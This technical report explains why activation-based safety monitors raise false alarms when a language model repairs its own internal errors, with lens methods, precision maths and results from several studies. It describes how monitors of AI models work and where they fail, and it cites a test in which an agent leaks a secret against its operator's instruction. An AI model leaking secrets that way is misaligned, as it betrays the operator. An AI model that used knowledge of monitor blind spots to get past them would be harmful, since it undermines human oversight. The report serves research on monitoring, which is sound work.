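# False alarms from activation monitors when a model corrects its own internal errors

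## What an activation monitor reads and what counts as a false alarm

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal state as the model runs and raises an alarm when that state looks wrong or dangerous. Its main attraction is that it is cheap. Using a second language model to check everything the first one reads and writes can double the running cost, while an activation monitor reads internal state that the first model already produces. Google DeepMind runs such monitors on its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best monitors cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

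A model's internal state can also contain a wrong answer partway through a computation, which the model then corrects before it responds. A monitor that reads the state at that moment reports a real error that needs no action. How much this matters depends on what the monitor reads and what its owner counts as a mistake.

### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list, draws in information from earlier tokens, and adds its own contribution. The list for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is called an activation, which De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) write as $h_t^{(\ell)}$ in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. The three models they tested have 32 layers each, so a response of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000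 activations. The model converts the last layer's list into a score for every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones, appends it to the text, and starts again at the first layer.

A model's leading candidate for the next token can change from one layer to the next. Researchers see this by sending a middle layer's activation straight to the model's output stage, a technique called the logit lens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a twelve-layer model, over 204,800 tokens, the leading candidate matched the true next token 3% of the time after the first layer and 39% of the time after the last. After "Abraham", the continuation "Lincoln" leads from the first layer onward. In another example, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the second-to-last layer. A reading taken one layer earlier would show "planet" in the lead, and would be accurate for that point in the computation.

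### From an activation to an alarm

A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. The usual kind is linear:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. To train the probe, developers collect activations from labelled cases, such as "an error is present" and "no error is present", and use a standard fitting procedure to find the $w$ and $b$ that best separate the two groups. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score rises as the activation lies further along it. The score from a probe fitted at layer 15 does not reflect what layers 16 to 32 do afterwards.

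A monitor produces many scores for one response, so it also needs a rule for combining them. Kramár and colleagues compare several rules, including the average over all tokens, the highest single score, and the peak of a running average in which each new token gets half the weight. Suppose nine tokens score 0.1 and one in the middle scores 0.95. The average is 0.185, the peak of the running average is about 0.52, and the maximum is 0.95. If the monitor raises an alarm above a threshold of 0.5, the average doesn't trigger it but the other two do. Many monitors raise an alarm at the first score to cross the threshold, which is equivalent to using the maximum.

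### Counting right and wrong alarms

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gives counts that illustrate the standard measures. In the test, an AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token for a software system, which its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before the first agent writes each reply or tool call, a probe reads the activation at the last token of the agent's input and scores the chance that this call will give the secret away. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls would raise an alarm in ordinary episodes where nobody asked for the secret. The test on Qwen3-32B, an open model, covered 1,825 calls made under pressure.

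| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call leaks the secret | 31 | 7 | 38 |
| Call does not leak | about 98 | about 1,689 | 1,787 |
| Total | about 129 | about 1,696 | 1,825 |

The approximate counts follow from Raghav's figure that 24% of the alarms were real leaks.

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 31 of 38, or 82%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do: about 98 of 1,787, or 5.5%. The base rate is how common harmful cases are among everything monitored, here 2.1%. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to need a response, here 24%. So the probe is wrong on only one harmless call in eighteen, and yet three alarms in four are false, because harmless calls outnumber leaks by 47 to 1. The general relation, with base rate $\pi$, is

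$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If one call in a thousand leaked and the probe performed exactly as before, precision would fall to about 1.5%.

Two further measures describe the scores without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it the same way for medical tests, as the chance that a random sick person's result exceeds a random healthy person's. Raghav's probe reaches 0.98 when each leaking call is compared only with other calls from the same scenario and round. That is compatible with a precision of 24%, because AUROC compares one harmful case with one harmless case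 and so doesn't depend on the base rate.

AUROC also does not measure when an alarm sounds. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and run on until they hit the length limit. A rule based only on length, which fires on the last permitted token, gets an almost perfect AUROC on this problem even though its warning always comes too late.

The other measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise. It is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, you can calculate it from one pair of rates by converting each rate to its position on a standard bell curve and subtracting. Raghav's rates give 0.90 − (−1.60) = 2.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. *A guide to measuring expert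 performance in forensic pattern matching* mentions another measure, A-prime, that researchers often prefer when they doubt that the widths are equal.

### Why many readings multiply false alarms

All of these rates depend on what counts as one case. A monitor that reads a response many times, and sounds if any single reading crosses the threshold, has many chances to be wrong. If each reading has false-positive rate $p$ and the $n$ readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

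$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten readings is 40%. It would be 81% if the monitor read every layer of a 32-layer model once, and more than 99% if it read a hundred tokens. By the same formula, keeping the total at 5% over ten readings requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per reading.

Real readings are not independent. Each layer adds to the list of numbers it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, and a probe that misreads one token in a passage tends to misread the next. If ten readings always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single reading, and the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%. Actual monitors fall between this and full independence. In Raghav's episodes where the agent never gave in, the median number of scored calls was 23. For 23 independent calls, the formula gives a 69% chance of at least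 one alarm. Only 59% of the episodes had one, because the alarms clustered in the same episodes. That is roughly what 17 independent calls would produce, so this reduced false alarms only a little. Dependence can't be relied on to offset a loose threshold unless its effect has been measured.

### Three ways an alarm can come about

If a monitor raises an alarm while a model is halfway through an arithmetic problem, the running total may have been correct, in which case the monitor misread the model's state. The total may also have been wrong, but the model corrected it before answering. Or the total may have been wrong and the model gave the user a wrong answer.

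Only the last of these needed a response. The other two are false alarms, if a false alarm is any alarm on a case that needed no response, but they have different causes. More training data or a better-chosen layer can reduce misreadings. Alarms on self-corrected errors, the subject of this report, can become more frequent as the probe improves, because a perfect detector of "an error is present now" would sound on every error the model was about to repair.

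Some evaluations don't distinguish alarms on errors the model later corrects from alarms on steps that were correct from the start. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a safe response triggers an alarm at any step. In its mathematics experiment, a response is safe if its final answer is right, so both kinds of alarm count as false when the model reaches the right answer. This is a sensible way to count interruptions, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to fix the probe or change what the probe predicts.

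An internal error can also be harmless without being corrected. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 written reasoning traces that contained an error but still ended in the right answer. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion. Seven concerned side claims, seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the conclusion, and two undermined the argument for the answer. For someone who cares only about the answer, an alarm on any of the 24 would have been unnecessary, but at most a third of the errors were self-corrected.

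Raghav's probe raised another kind of false alarm. In episodes where the operator allowed the agent to share the value, the probe still flagged nearly every disclosure made just after the agent had read the value. The probe correctly detected that a disclosure was coming, but these were false alarms because the disclosures were permitted.

### The hospital distinction

Hospitals met this problem long before AI developers did, and have formal terms for it. A non-actionable alarm identifies the patient's condition correctly but requires no intervention. For example, a patient's blood oxygen may dip below the limit, set off the bedside monitor, and recover within moments. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives these transient low-oxygen alarms as a standard example. An alarm on an error that a model corrects itself is the counterpart of a non-actionable alarm.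 Hospitals reserve the term "false alarm" for measurement artifacts. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* (Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2023) describes how these often arise when staff clear a patient's airway or change the patient's position. Here, "false alarm" covers both kinds.

*Medical electrical equipment* (2020), an amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for medical alarm systems, defines an alarm condition as clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act within the time implied by the alarm's priority to prevent harm. It is clinically non-actionable if the panel would agree that no action is expected in that time. A false positive is never actionable, but a true positive, which the IEC defines as an alarm condition with a valid triggering event, can be either.

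Because the definition includes a time limit, a high-priority alarm about something that could wait an hour counts as non-actionable, even though somebody will eventually have to act. An alarm about a condition the staff already know of also counts as non-actionable.

Applying this to real records takes some interpretation. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) sorts alarms from intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin by whether staff changed the patient's breathing support or medication within a set window afterwards. Checking on the patient does not count, although IEC would accept it as an action. If staff missed an alarm they should have answered, the rule labels it non-actionable because the record shows no intervention. Developers of language models are better placed because, in a test environment, they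 can leave the model alone after an alarm and see whether the error reaches the output, which a hospital could not do with a patient.

### Correction across layers and correction across tokens

A model can correct an error in two places. One is across layers, within the computation of a single token, as when "moon" overtakes "planet". In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) calls a stretch of middle layers that favours the wrong answer before later layers reverse it a wrong-dip. The correction leaves no trace in the text because it finishes before the token exists. A monitor can therefore check the later layers and still raise its alarm before the model writes the token.

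Correction across tokens happens when a model writes a wrong step in its reasoning and then writes a better one some tokens later. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasoningFlow* that reasoning models check a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. Steps written as explicit corrections were more likely to be right than the ones they replaced. They also found that most wrong steps never feed into the final answer, whether or not the model corrects them.

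A model can correct an error without writing the correction down. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning. The reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning any error. Models often gave the right final answer after planted errors of this kind. Without planted errors, each model they tested reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in no more than 1.9% of problems, so the planted cases are a poor guide to how often silent correction happens in ordinary use.

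Waiting for the later layers delays a monitor by a fraction of one token's computation. A written correction, however, may come many sentences later or not at all, and an agent with access to tools may act on the error in the meantime.

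## How often models are wrong inside and right at the output

If a model corrects a share $r$ of its internal errors before it responds, even a perfect detector of those errors predicts wrong outputs with a precision of only $1-r$. Anyone building a monitor therefore needs an estimate of $r$ first. Published estimates range from 10% or less to more than 75%, mostly because researchers produced the errors and read the model's internal state in different ways.

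### Reading an answer out of a middle layer

To show that a middle layer holds a wrong answer, a researcher first has to turn an activation into an answer. For the simplest method, the logit lens, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, give the formula

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})$$

where Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output stage, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into one score per token.

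*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a middle layer stores information in the format the output stage expects, which is often not the case. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The reading is also only correlational. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the model may rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens.

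The tuned lens adds a translation step:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

Researchers fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constants $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to bring the translated reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This can hide errors that the model later corrects, because a translator that has learned the usual final prediction can introduce the correction itself. In Deng's experiments, the wrong-dip shrank with a tuned lens trained on sentences like the test sentences and returned with one trained on general text.

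The tuned lens also reads numbers badly. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues tried to recover the earlier pieces of a long number from the activation at its last token. A probe designed around the wave-like pattern models use to store numbers recovered the piece just before the last one 99% of the time. The tuned lens recovered number pieces only about half the time, and none more than two tokens back. When a lens shows a wrong value halfway through a calculation, it may be decoding the activation incorrectly.

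A technique called a patchscope avoids translation by transplanting the activation. The researcher runs the model on the test prompt, copies an activation from a middle layer, pastes it into a second run on a neutral prompt, and lets that run finish. The remaining layers still operate, but without access to the original text, so the output depends on what the copied activation carried. If the wrong token comes out, the activation was able to cause it, which no lens reading can establish. A low patchscope reading is weaker evidence, since the neutral prompt may not bring out a preference the activation carries.

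### An unfinished answer can look like a wrong one

Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used the tuned lens to track four models' top guesses for the next token. By the last layer, the models had replaced roughly 60 to 80% of their top guesses from the early layers. These early guesses are placeholders that the models use before they have taken in the context, so replacing them is not correcting an error. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", compared with 33% of the final predictions.

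Placeholders can last well beyond the first few layers. On multiple-choice questions, the models moved the valid options to the top in the first half of the network, then kept switching between them. Pythia favoured option A in the middle layers. When Pythia classified the sentiment of a review, "positive" led on average until the last layer. On a negative review, that default looks like a wrong answer corrected in the last layer.

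Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines a 44-layer model in which the correct result of a large addition emerged only around layers 35 to 40, and the numbers read from earlier layers were unrelated to it. Results of small additions appeared by about layer 26. At layer 20, the model would not yet have computed a sum, so a probe for wrong sums there would raise alarms that were misreadings. Moving the probe to a later layer could remove them.

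### Measuring the wrong-dip with matched pairs

Deng separates defaults from errors by testing prompts in pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ only in an element that reverses the right answer, and they share the same two candidate answers. Of the 278 pairs, 200 flip a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 change a permission. For each prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, the score is the lead of one answer over the other:

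$$m_x(\ell) = \text{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{pos}}) - \text{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{neg}})$$

A logit is the score that the output stage gives a token. Deng then subtracts one prompt's lead from the other's:

$$D(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell)$$

Here is an invented example for a 32-layer model. Prompt $a$ reads "The guard may open the gate. Is the guard allowed to open it?" Prompt $b$ has "may not" instead of "may". The candidate answers are "yes" and "no".

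| Layer | Lead of "yes" after "may" | Lead of "yes" after "may not" | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 32 | 4.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 |

At layer 24 "yes" still leads after both prompts, so someone who checked only the second prompt, where the right answer is "no", would record an error. Subtracting one lead from the other cancels the general leaning towards "yes" and shows that the lead is already larger where "yes" is right. At layer 16 the difference itself has the wrong sign, because "yes" has a larger lead where the right answer is "no".

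The size of the wrong-dip is the largest magnitude $D$ reaches with the opposite sign to its final value, between 25% and 90% of the model's depth, which here is 0.6. Commit depth is the last point, as a fraction of the model's depth, at which the sign of $D$ disagrees with the output. If these rows were the only layers, commit depth would be 20/32, or about 0.63.

The method has two limits for predicting false alarms. First, it defines "wrong" as opposed to the model's own final answer. In these tests that is nearly the same as incorrect, since every model got at least 97% of the pairs right, but an error that reached the output would not appear as a dip, so the method can't measure the share of errors that get corrected. Second, a monitor in use reads one prompt and has no twin to subtract, so it could raise false alarms on the default leanings that Deng's method cancels as well as on the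 dips.

Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found the dip in the middle layers. Transplanted activations also produced the wrong token, so the dip is not purely an artifact of the lens. To test whether later layers make the correction, Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but 11% of answers flipped in the third of items with the deepest dips, compared with none in the third with the shallowest. The items with the deepest dips also fail more often after some kinds of compression.

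### How the dip varies with model, task and training

Developers usually train a base model, which predicts text, and then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning. Deng used the transplant method to compare the dip before and after this step.

| Model | Change in dip after instruction tuning | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | no |
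| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | no |

Instruction tuning deepened the dip in every Qwen2.5 model with at least 3 billion parameters. It made the dip slightly shallower in Llama-3-8B, which is close in size to Qwen2.5-7B. The dip also became shallower in the newer Qwen3-8B, though that change could be noise. An estimate from one model family therefore can't be applied to another, and may not even hold for the next generation of the same family. Commit depth also varied, from 0.34 in the instruction-tuned Mistral to 0.55 to 0.59 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, so a probe at mid-depth would typically read Mistral after it had settled and the large Qwen models before they had.

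The size of the dip depends at least as much on the task as on the model family. Deng built another 200 pairs that test who did what to whom. On these, the dip was 0.47 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 on the original pairs, which test negation and similar changes. Llama looks almost free of dips if you test it only on the original pairs, but its dip on who did what to whom is deeper than Qwen's on the original pairs.

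The choice of measurement method can change the size of the dip and reverse the ranking of models. The raw logit lens put Llama's dip at 0.72, while the transplant method put it at 0.023, about thirty times smaller. On a set of held-out items, the lens gave dips of 0.716 for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.487 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while transplants gave 0.049 and 0.129. A developer who relied on the lens would conclude that Llama was more prone to internal errors, but the causal measurement from transplants indicates that Qwen was. The size of the dip also depends on how the answer is worded. In short stories with two answer options, dips were around 0.2 when Deng compared the option letters and around 1 when Deng compared the full wording of the options.

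Training can deepen the dip without this showing in the model's answers. Deng fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on correct outputs alone, which took about 30 seconds on one GPU. Accuracy on new combinations of words and sentence frames rose from 96.5% to 100%, while the causal dip rose from 0.129 to 0.360. The same fine-tuning raised the dip from 0.230 to 0.378 in Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 0.049 to 0.021 in Llama-3-8B. When Deng added a training penalty for leaning the wrong way in the middle layers, Qwen2.5-1.5B also reached 100% accuracy, with a dip of only 0.043.

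The 1.5B result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Even so, it shows that output tests can't establish that a monitor's false-alarm rate has stayed the same after a model update. Establishing that requires retesting the monitor.

None of these figures measures how often a model is wrong inside and right at the output. An average dip of 0.360 could come from a moderate dip on most items or a deep one on a few, and a monitor with a fixed threshold would raise very different numbers of alarms in the two cases. Deng's closest figure to a rate is a "late-binding rate" of 13 to 19% in the 32-billion-parameter models, presumably the share of pairs whose preference settles late. But it comes from the logit lens, which Deng's comparison shows to be unreliable across model families.

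### Correction during written reasoning

Rates are easier to measure when a model reasons in writing, because researchers can check both the reasoning and the answer. Phan and colleagues ran their planted-error test on three versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, using one error that GPT-5 wrote for each problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their reasoning in 55 to 78% of runs. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500 problems, they recovered silently in 41 to 59% of runs.

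Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered openly in 42.7% of GSM8K runs and silently in 20.1%. On MATH500, it recovered openly in 81.9% of runs and silently in 10.8%. So one model may correct in writing the same kind of error that another corrects silently.

Silent recovery persisted in every test the researchers ran of two ordinary explanations. The models might have memorised the answers, so the researchers wrote new problems that no training set could contain. The models might instead have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh, so the researchers hid the question in one test and required the answer to begin "Based on my thinking above" in another.

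They also trained linear probes to distinguish activations in recovered runs from activations in ordinary runs with correct reasoning. The probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.996 or more, even though both ended in right answers. A monitor built on such a probe would score very well in testing but raise a false alarm on nearly every recovered run. Recovered and unrecovered runs also differed internally, so a probe might be able to tell them apart.

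The table gives the GSM8K results without planted errors. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | Wrong reasoning, right answer | Share of wrong reasoning repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 15.6% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9% |

Models recovered from natural errors in at most 1.9% of all ordinary runs. This isn't comparable with the 55 to 78% recovery rate for planted errors, because most ordinary runs contained no error, while every planted run did. Among ordinary runs whose reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the recovery rate is 5 to 11%, which is still far below the planted rate and is based on a small number of problems.

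Out of 1,000 ordinary problems, R1-8B would reach a wrong conclusion on about 175 and still answer 19 of those correctly. A perfect detector of wrong conclusions would raise 175 alarms, 19 of them false, for a precision of 89%. Someone using the planted-error rate instead would predict 96 to 137 false alarms and a precision of 22% to 45%, and might well abandon a useful monitor.

The gap probably exists because planted errors usually fall on problems the model can solve. R1-8B answers 84% of these problems correctly without help. Its natural errors fall on the remaining problems and a few others, where the cause of the mistake also makes it hard to correct. Planted errors may be a better guide when mistakes come from outside the model, for example when a tool returns a wrong number to an agent that could have worked out the right one.

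The 5 to 11% leaves out errors that a model writes and then fixes before reaching its conclusion. A monitor that reads every token would also read those errors, so its share could be higher. Results on draft answers suggest that models rarely correct an answer once they have settled on it. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to reflect on a draft and to abstain when unsure, reports 747 wrong first drafts. Reflection corrected 82 of them (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct drafts. Another 262 responses ended without a substantive answer. If all 262 began as wrong drafts and the monitor's owner regards abstaining as harmless, up to 46% of alarms on wrong drafts would have been unnecessary.

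Models can visibly recheck their answers at length and correct few of them. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer. Depending on the test, the models used 17 to 48% of their tokens on this reflection, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of it confirmed the answer they already had.

Models openly correct themselves less often when researchers disturb their activations directly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant concept to the activations at every token, which could make a model asked about probability start writing about body positions. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of runs, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. These figures exclude any errors the models corrected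 silently.

There were no restarts in 7,892 undisturbed runs, but the prompts asked for simple explanations that the models already handled well, so these runs provide little evidence about natural errors. In the disturbed runs, adding one sentence that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. The rate thus depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an operator who edits the standing instructions may change it without meaning to.

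### Later layers can also do damage

A middle-layer error would be a safe thing to ignore if later layers only ever improved the answer. They don't. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, define two rates that keep improvement and damage apart. The fix rate between neighbouring layers is the share of tokens predicted wrongly at layer $\ell$ and correctly at layer $\ell+1$. The break rate is the share that go from correct to wrong. If $a_\ell$ is the share predicted correctly at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer, then

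$$a_L - a_0 = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\text{Fix}_\ell - \text{Break}_\ell\right)$$

The study found that fixes outnumbered breaks in the later layers. It used ten GSM8K problems and a model that fills in masked words over many passes, whereas most language models write from left to right. It also counted a prediction as correct when it matched the model's final output. Predictions rarely match that output in the first layers and often match it in the last, so fixes would almost inevitably outnumber breaks under this measure. A developer would learn more by computing the two rates against true answers.

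Štefánik and colleagues did use true answers. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B to read off the result of a calculation. In more than 10% of division cases, the fifth layer turned a correct result from the layer before into a wrong one. When the model's final answer was wrong, a probe at some layer had still recovered the right result in 26.3% of multiplication errors and 94.4% of division errors. Those percentages are generous because a correct reading at any layer counts. Removing layers gave firmer evidence. For each operation, the researchers deleted the three layers that broke the most results, one at a time. Each deletion cut division errors by between 27 and 64%, but only one of the three deletions for multiplication helped.

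A correct reading in an early layer doesn't assure a monitor that the final answer will be correct. A late change in the answer also doesn't show whether the model corrected an error or introduced one. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text, in cases where the two conflict. Abrupt late shifts happened at similar depths whether the final answer was right or wrong, but their direction did matter. In 89% of the conflicts that the models resolved correctly, they moved towards the picture or held steady. When they failed, later layers tended to move the answer from the picture towards the text. A monitor can use direction only if its developer knows beforehand which source to trust.

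Some errors form early and persist to the output. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own written caption. They traced the wrong answer through the model's layers when it was given only the caption. The wrong answer typically took over at 12% of the model's depth and usually stayed unchanged to the end. In 84.9% of the clips, it had formed before the output layer.

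These cases show that an early wrong reading may well need an alarm. They can't show how often it does, because Fan and colleagues selected clips with wrong final answers, which excludes every error the model corrected. Their warning that logit-lens readings are noisy in early layers also applies to the 12% figure.

### The closest measurements on safety monitors

Nobody appears to have counted how many of a deployed safety probe's alarms are triggered by errors that the model then corrects. Deng measured preferences between two prepared answers, and the work on reasoning mostly concerns mathematics problems. A developer can't learn from either how often a probe for deception or cyberattacks, for example, would raise an unnecessary alarm.

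The nearest evidence concerns harmful requests that a model refuses anyway. A refusal isn't a self-corrected error, because the model may never have leaned towards helping. But from the point of view of someone who only wants to stop harmful replies, an alarm on a refused request is just as unnecessary. (Someone tracking users who seek help with attacks may still want it.)

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) put 647 requests to a model at three levels of bluntness and ran four text guards on them, which are separate models that read the text and flag harmful requests. Every guard, at every level, caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. The ratio of these shares averaged 3.5 when thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 1.7 at 10%. If a model refused half of all harmful requests, a ratio of 3.5 would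 mean that 78% of the alarms on harmful requests were for requests the model was going to refuse, and a ratio of 1.7 would mean 63%.

Activation monitors show the same tendency. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations in 15 models. They reworded harmful and harmless requests to make them harder to classify, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. One of the better monitors read activations at the last token before the reply. At the median, the models refused 32% of the harmful requests, and the monitor flagged 94% of those and 18% of the ones they answered. Based on these figures, about 71% of its alarms on harmful requests were for requests that the model had refused.

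The true share is probably higher, because the researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which missed many. A check of 135 harmful requests that had been counted as answered found that only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in different words. The check covered answered requests in general, not just those this monitor flagged, so it can't give a corrected figure for the flagged ones.

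Mishra and colleagues also applied the same monitor's method to one layer at a time. In layers before about 40% of the model's depth, the score carried almost no information about whether that particular model would refuse. The score began to correlate with refusal at 40 to 50% of the depth, and the correlation grew stronger towards the final layers. A monitor that reads earlier layers may detect a harmful request correctly, but its score can't be used to tell whether the model is already going to refuse it.

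## Deciding what the alarm should predict

Developers built the monitors in that last test to detect harmful requests, and a request is still harmful when the model refuses it. A monitor meant to predict harmful replies needs different training labels. Similarly, a developer can train a probe to detect whether an error is present or to predict whether it will reach the output. These two probes should give different results on every error the model corrects.

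### How the training label sets the target

Suppose a model leans towards a wrong answer at layer 12 and has corrected it by layer 25. The developer labels the layer 12 activation 1 if the alarm should predict that an error is present, but 0 if it should predict that the final output is wrong.

A probe fitted in the standard way estimates the probability that the label is 1, given the activation $h$. Write $E$ for "an error is present" and $F$ for "the final output is wrong". A detector estimates $P(E \mid h)$. A predictor estimates

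$$P(F \mid h) = P(E \mid h)\,P(F \mid E, h) + P(\text{no } E \mid h)\,P(F \mid \text{no } E, h)$$

$P(F \mid E, h)$ is the chance that an error survives to the output. Changing the label can help the monitor distinguish corrected errors from harmful ones only if the activation contains information about which errors will survive.

In an invented example, a model makes 20 internal errors in 100 responses and corrects 15 of them, and its other 80 responses are right. A perfect error detector raises 20 alarms, of which only 5 need action. If the activations contain no information about which errors will survive, the best possible predictor of survival gives all 20 cases a score of 0.25. A threshold below 0.25 then raises all 20 alarms, with the same 25% precision as the detector, and a threshold above 0.25 raises none. The scores match the real odds, but no threshold removes the false alarms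 and keeps the true ones. Phan and colleagues found internal differences between recovered and unrecovered runs, which suggests that activations do sometimes contain signs of whether an error will survive.

An outcome label also contains luck, because the same half-finished reasoning can end well on one run and badly on the next. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use a label that averages the luck out. They define the continuation value of a partial response as the probability that a continuation from that point ends in a correct answer, and estimate it by running $K$ continuations:

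$$V(s) = P(\text{right answer} \mid s) \approx \frac{\text{number of continuations that end right}}{K}$$

Here $s$ is the problem plus the reasoning so far. This is close to a direct label for "the model will recover from here", but labelling each point takes $K$ extra runs.

Sometimes the outcome is not settled yet. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off two small models' reasoning at various points and let them continue several times from each point. In 148 cases, between one and three of the first four continuations succeeded. After eight continuations, 55 of these cases still had three to five successes. No probe could reliably predict how a single run from such a point would end, because the result depended on tokens the model had not yet picked.

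An outcome label is also specific to one version of a model, because it depends on everything that affects the outcome after the monitor's reading, including later layers, the standing instructions and any tools. If an update makes the model correct fewer of its errors, a predictor trained before the update will underestimate the danger.

### A detector that did not predict failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe that detects errors can also predict which errors will make the final answer wrong. They generated 1,400 arithmetic traces from 500 problems of two to four steps. In 900 traces, they replaced the result of one step with a wrong value and carried it through the later steps. They used five kinds of error, such as adding one to the result or multiplying it by ten.

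They then trained linear probes to separate clean contexts from corrupted ones in four models, one of which they ran both with and without extended reasoning. The last column shows how well the same probes detect spoiled answers, which are wrong with the planted error and right without it. It gives the probability that, among traces with a planted error, one with a spoiled answer scores higher than one without.

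| Model | AUROC for detecting the planted error | AUROC for predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

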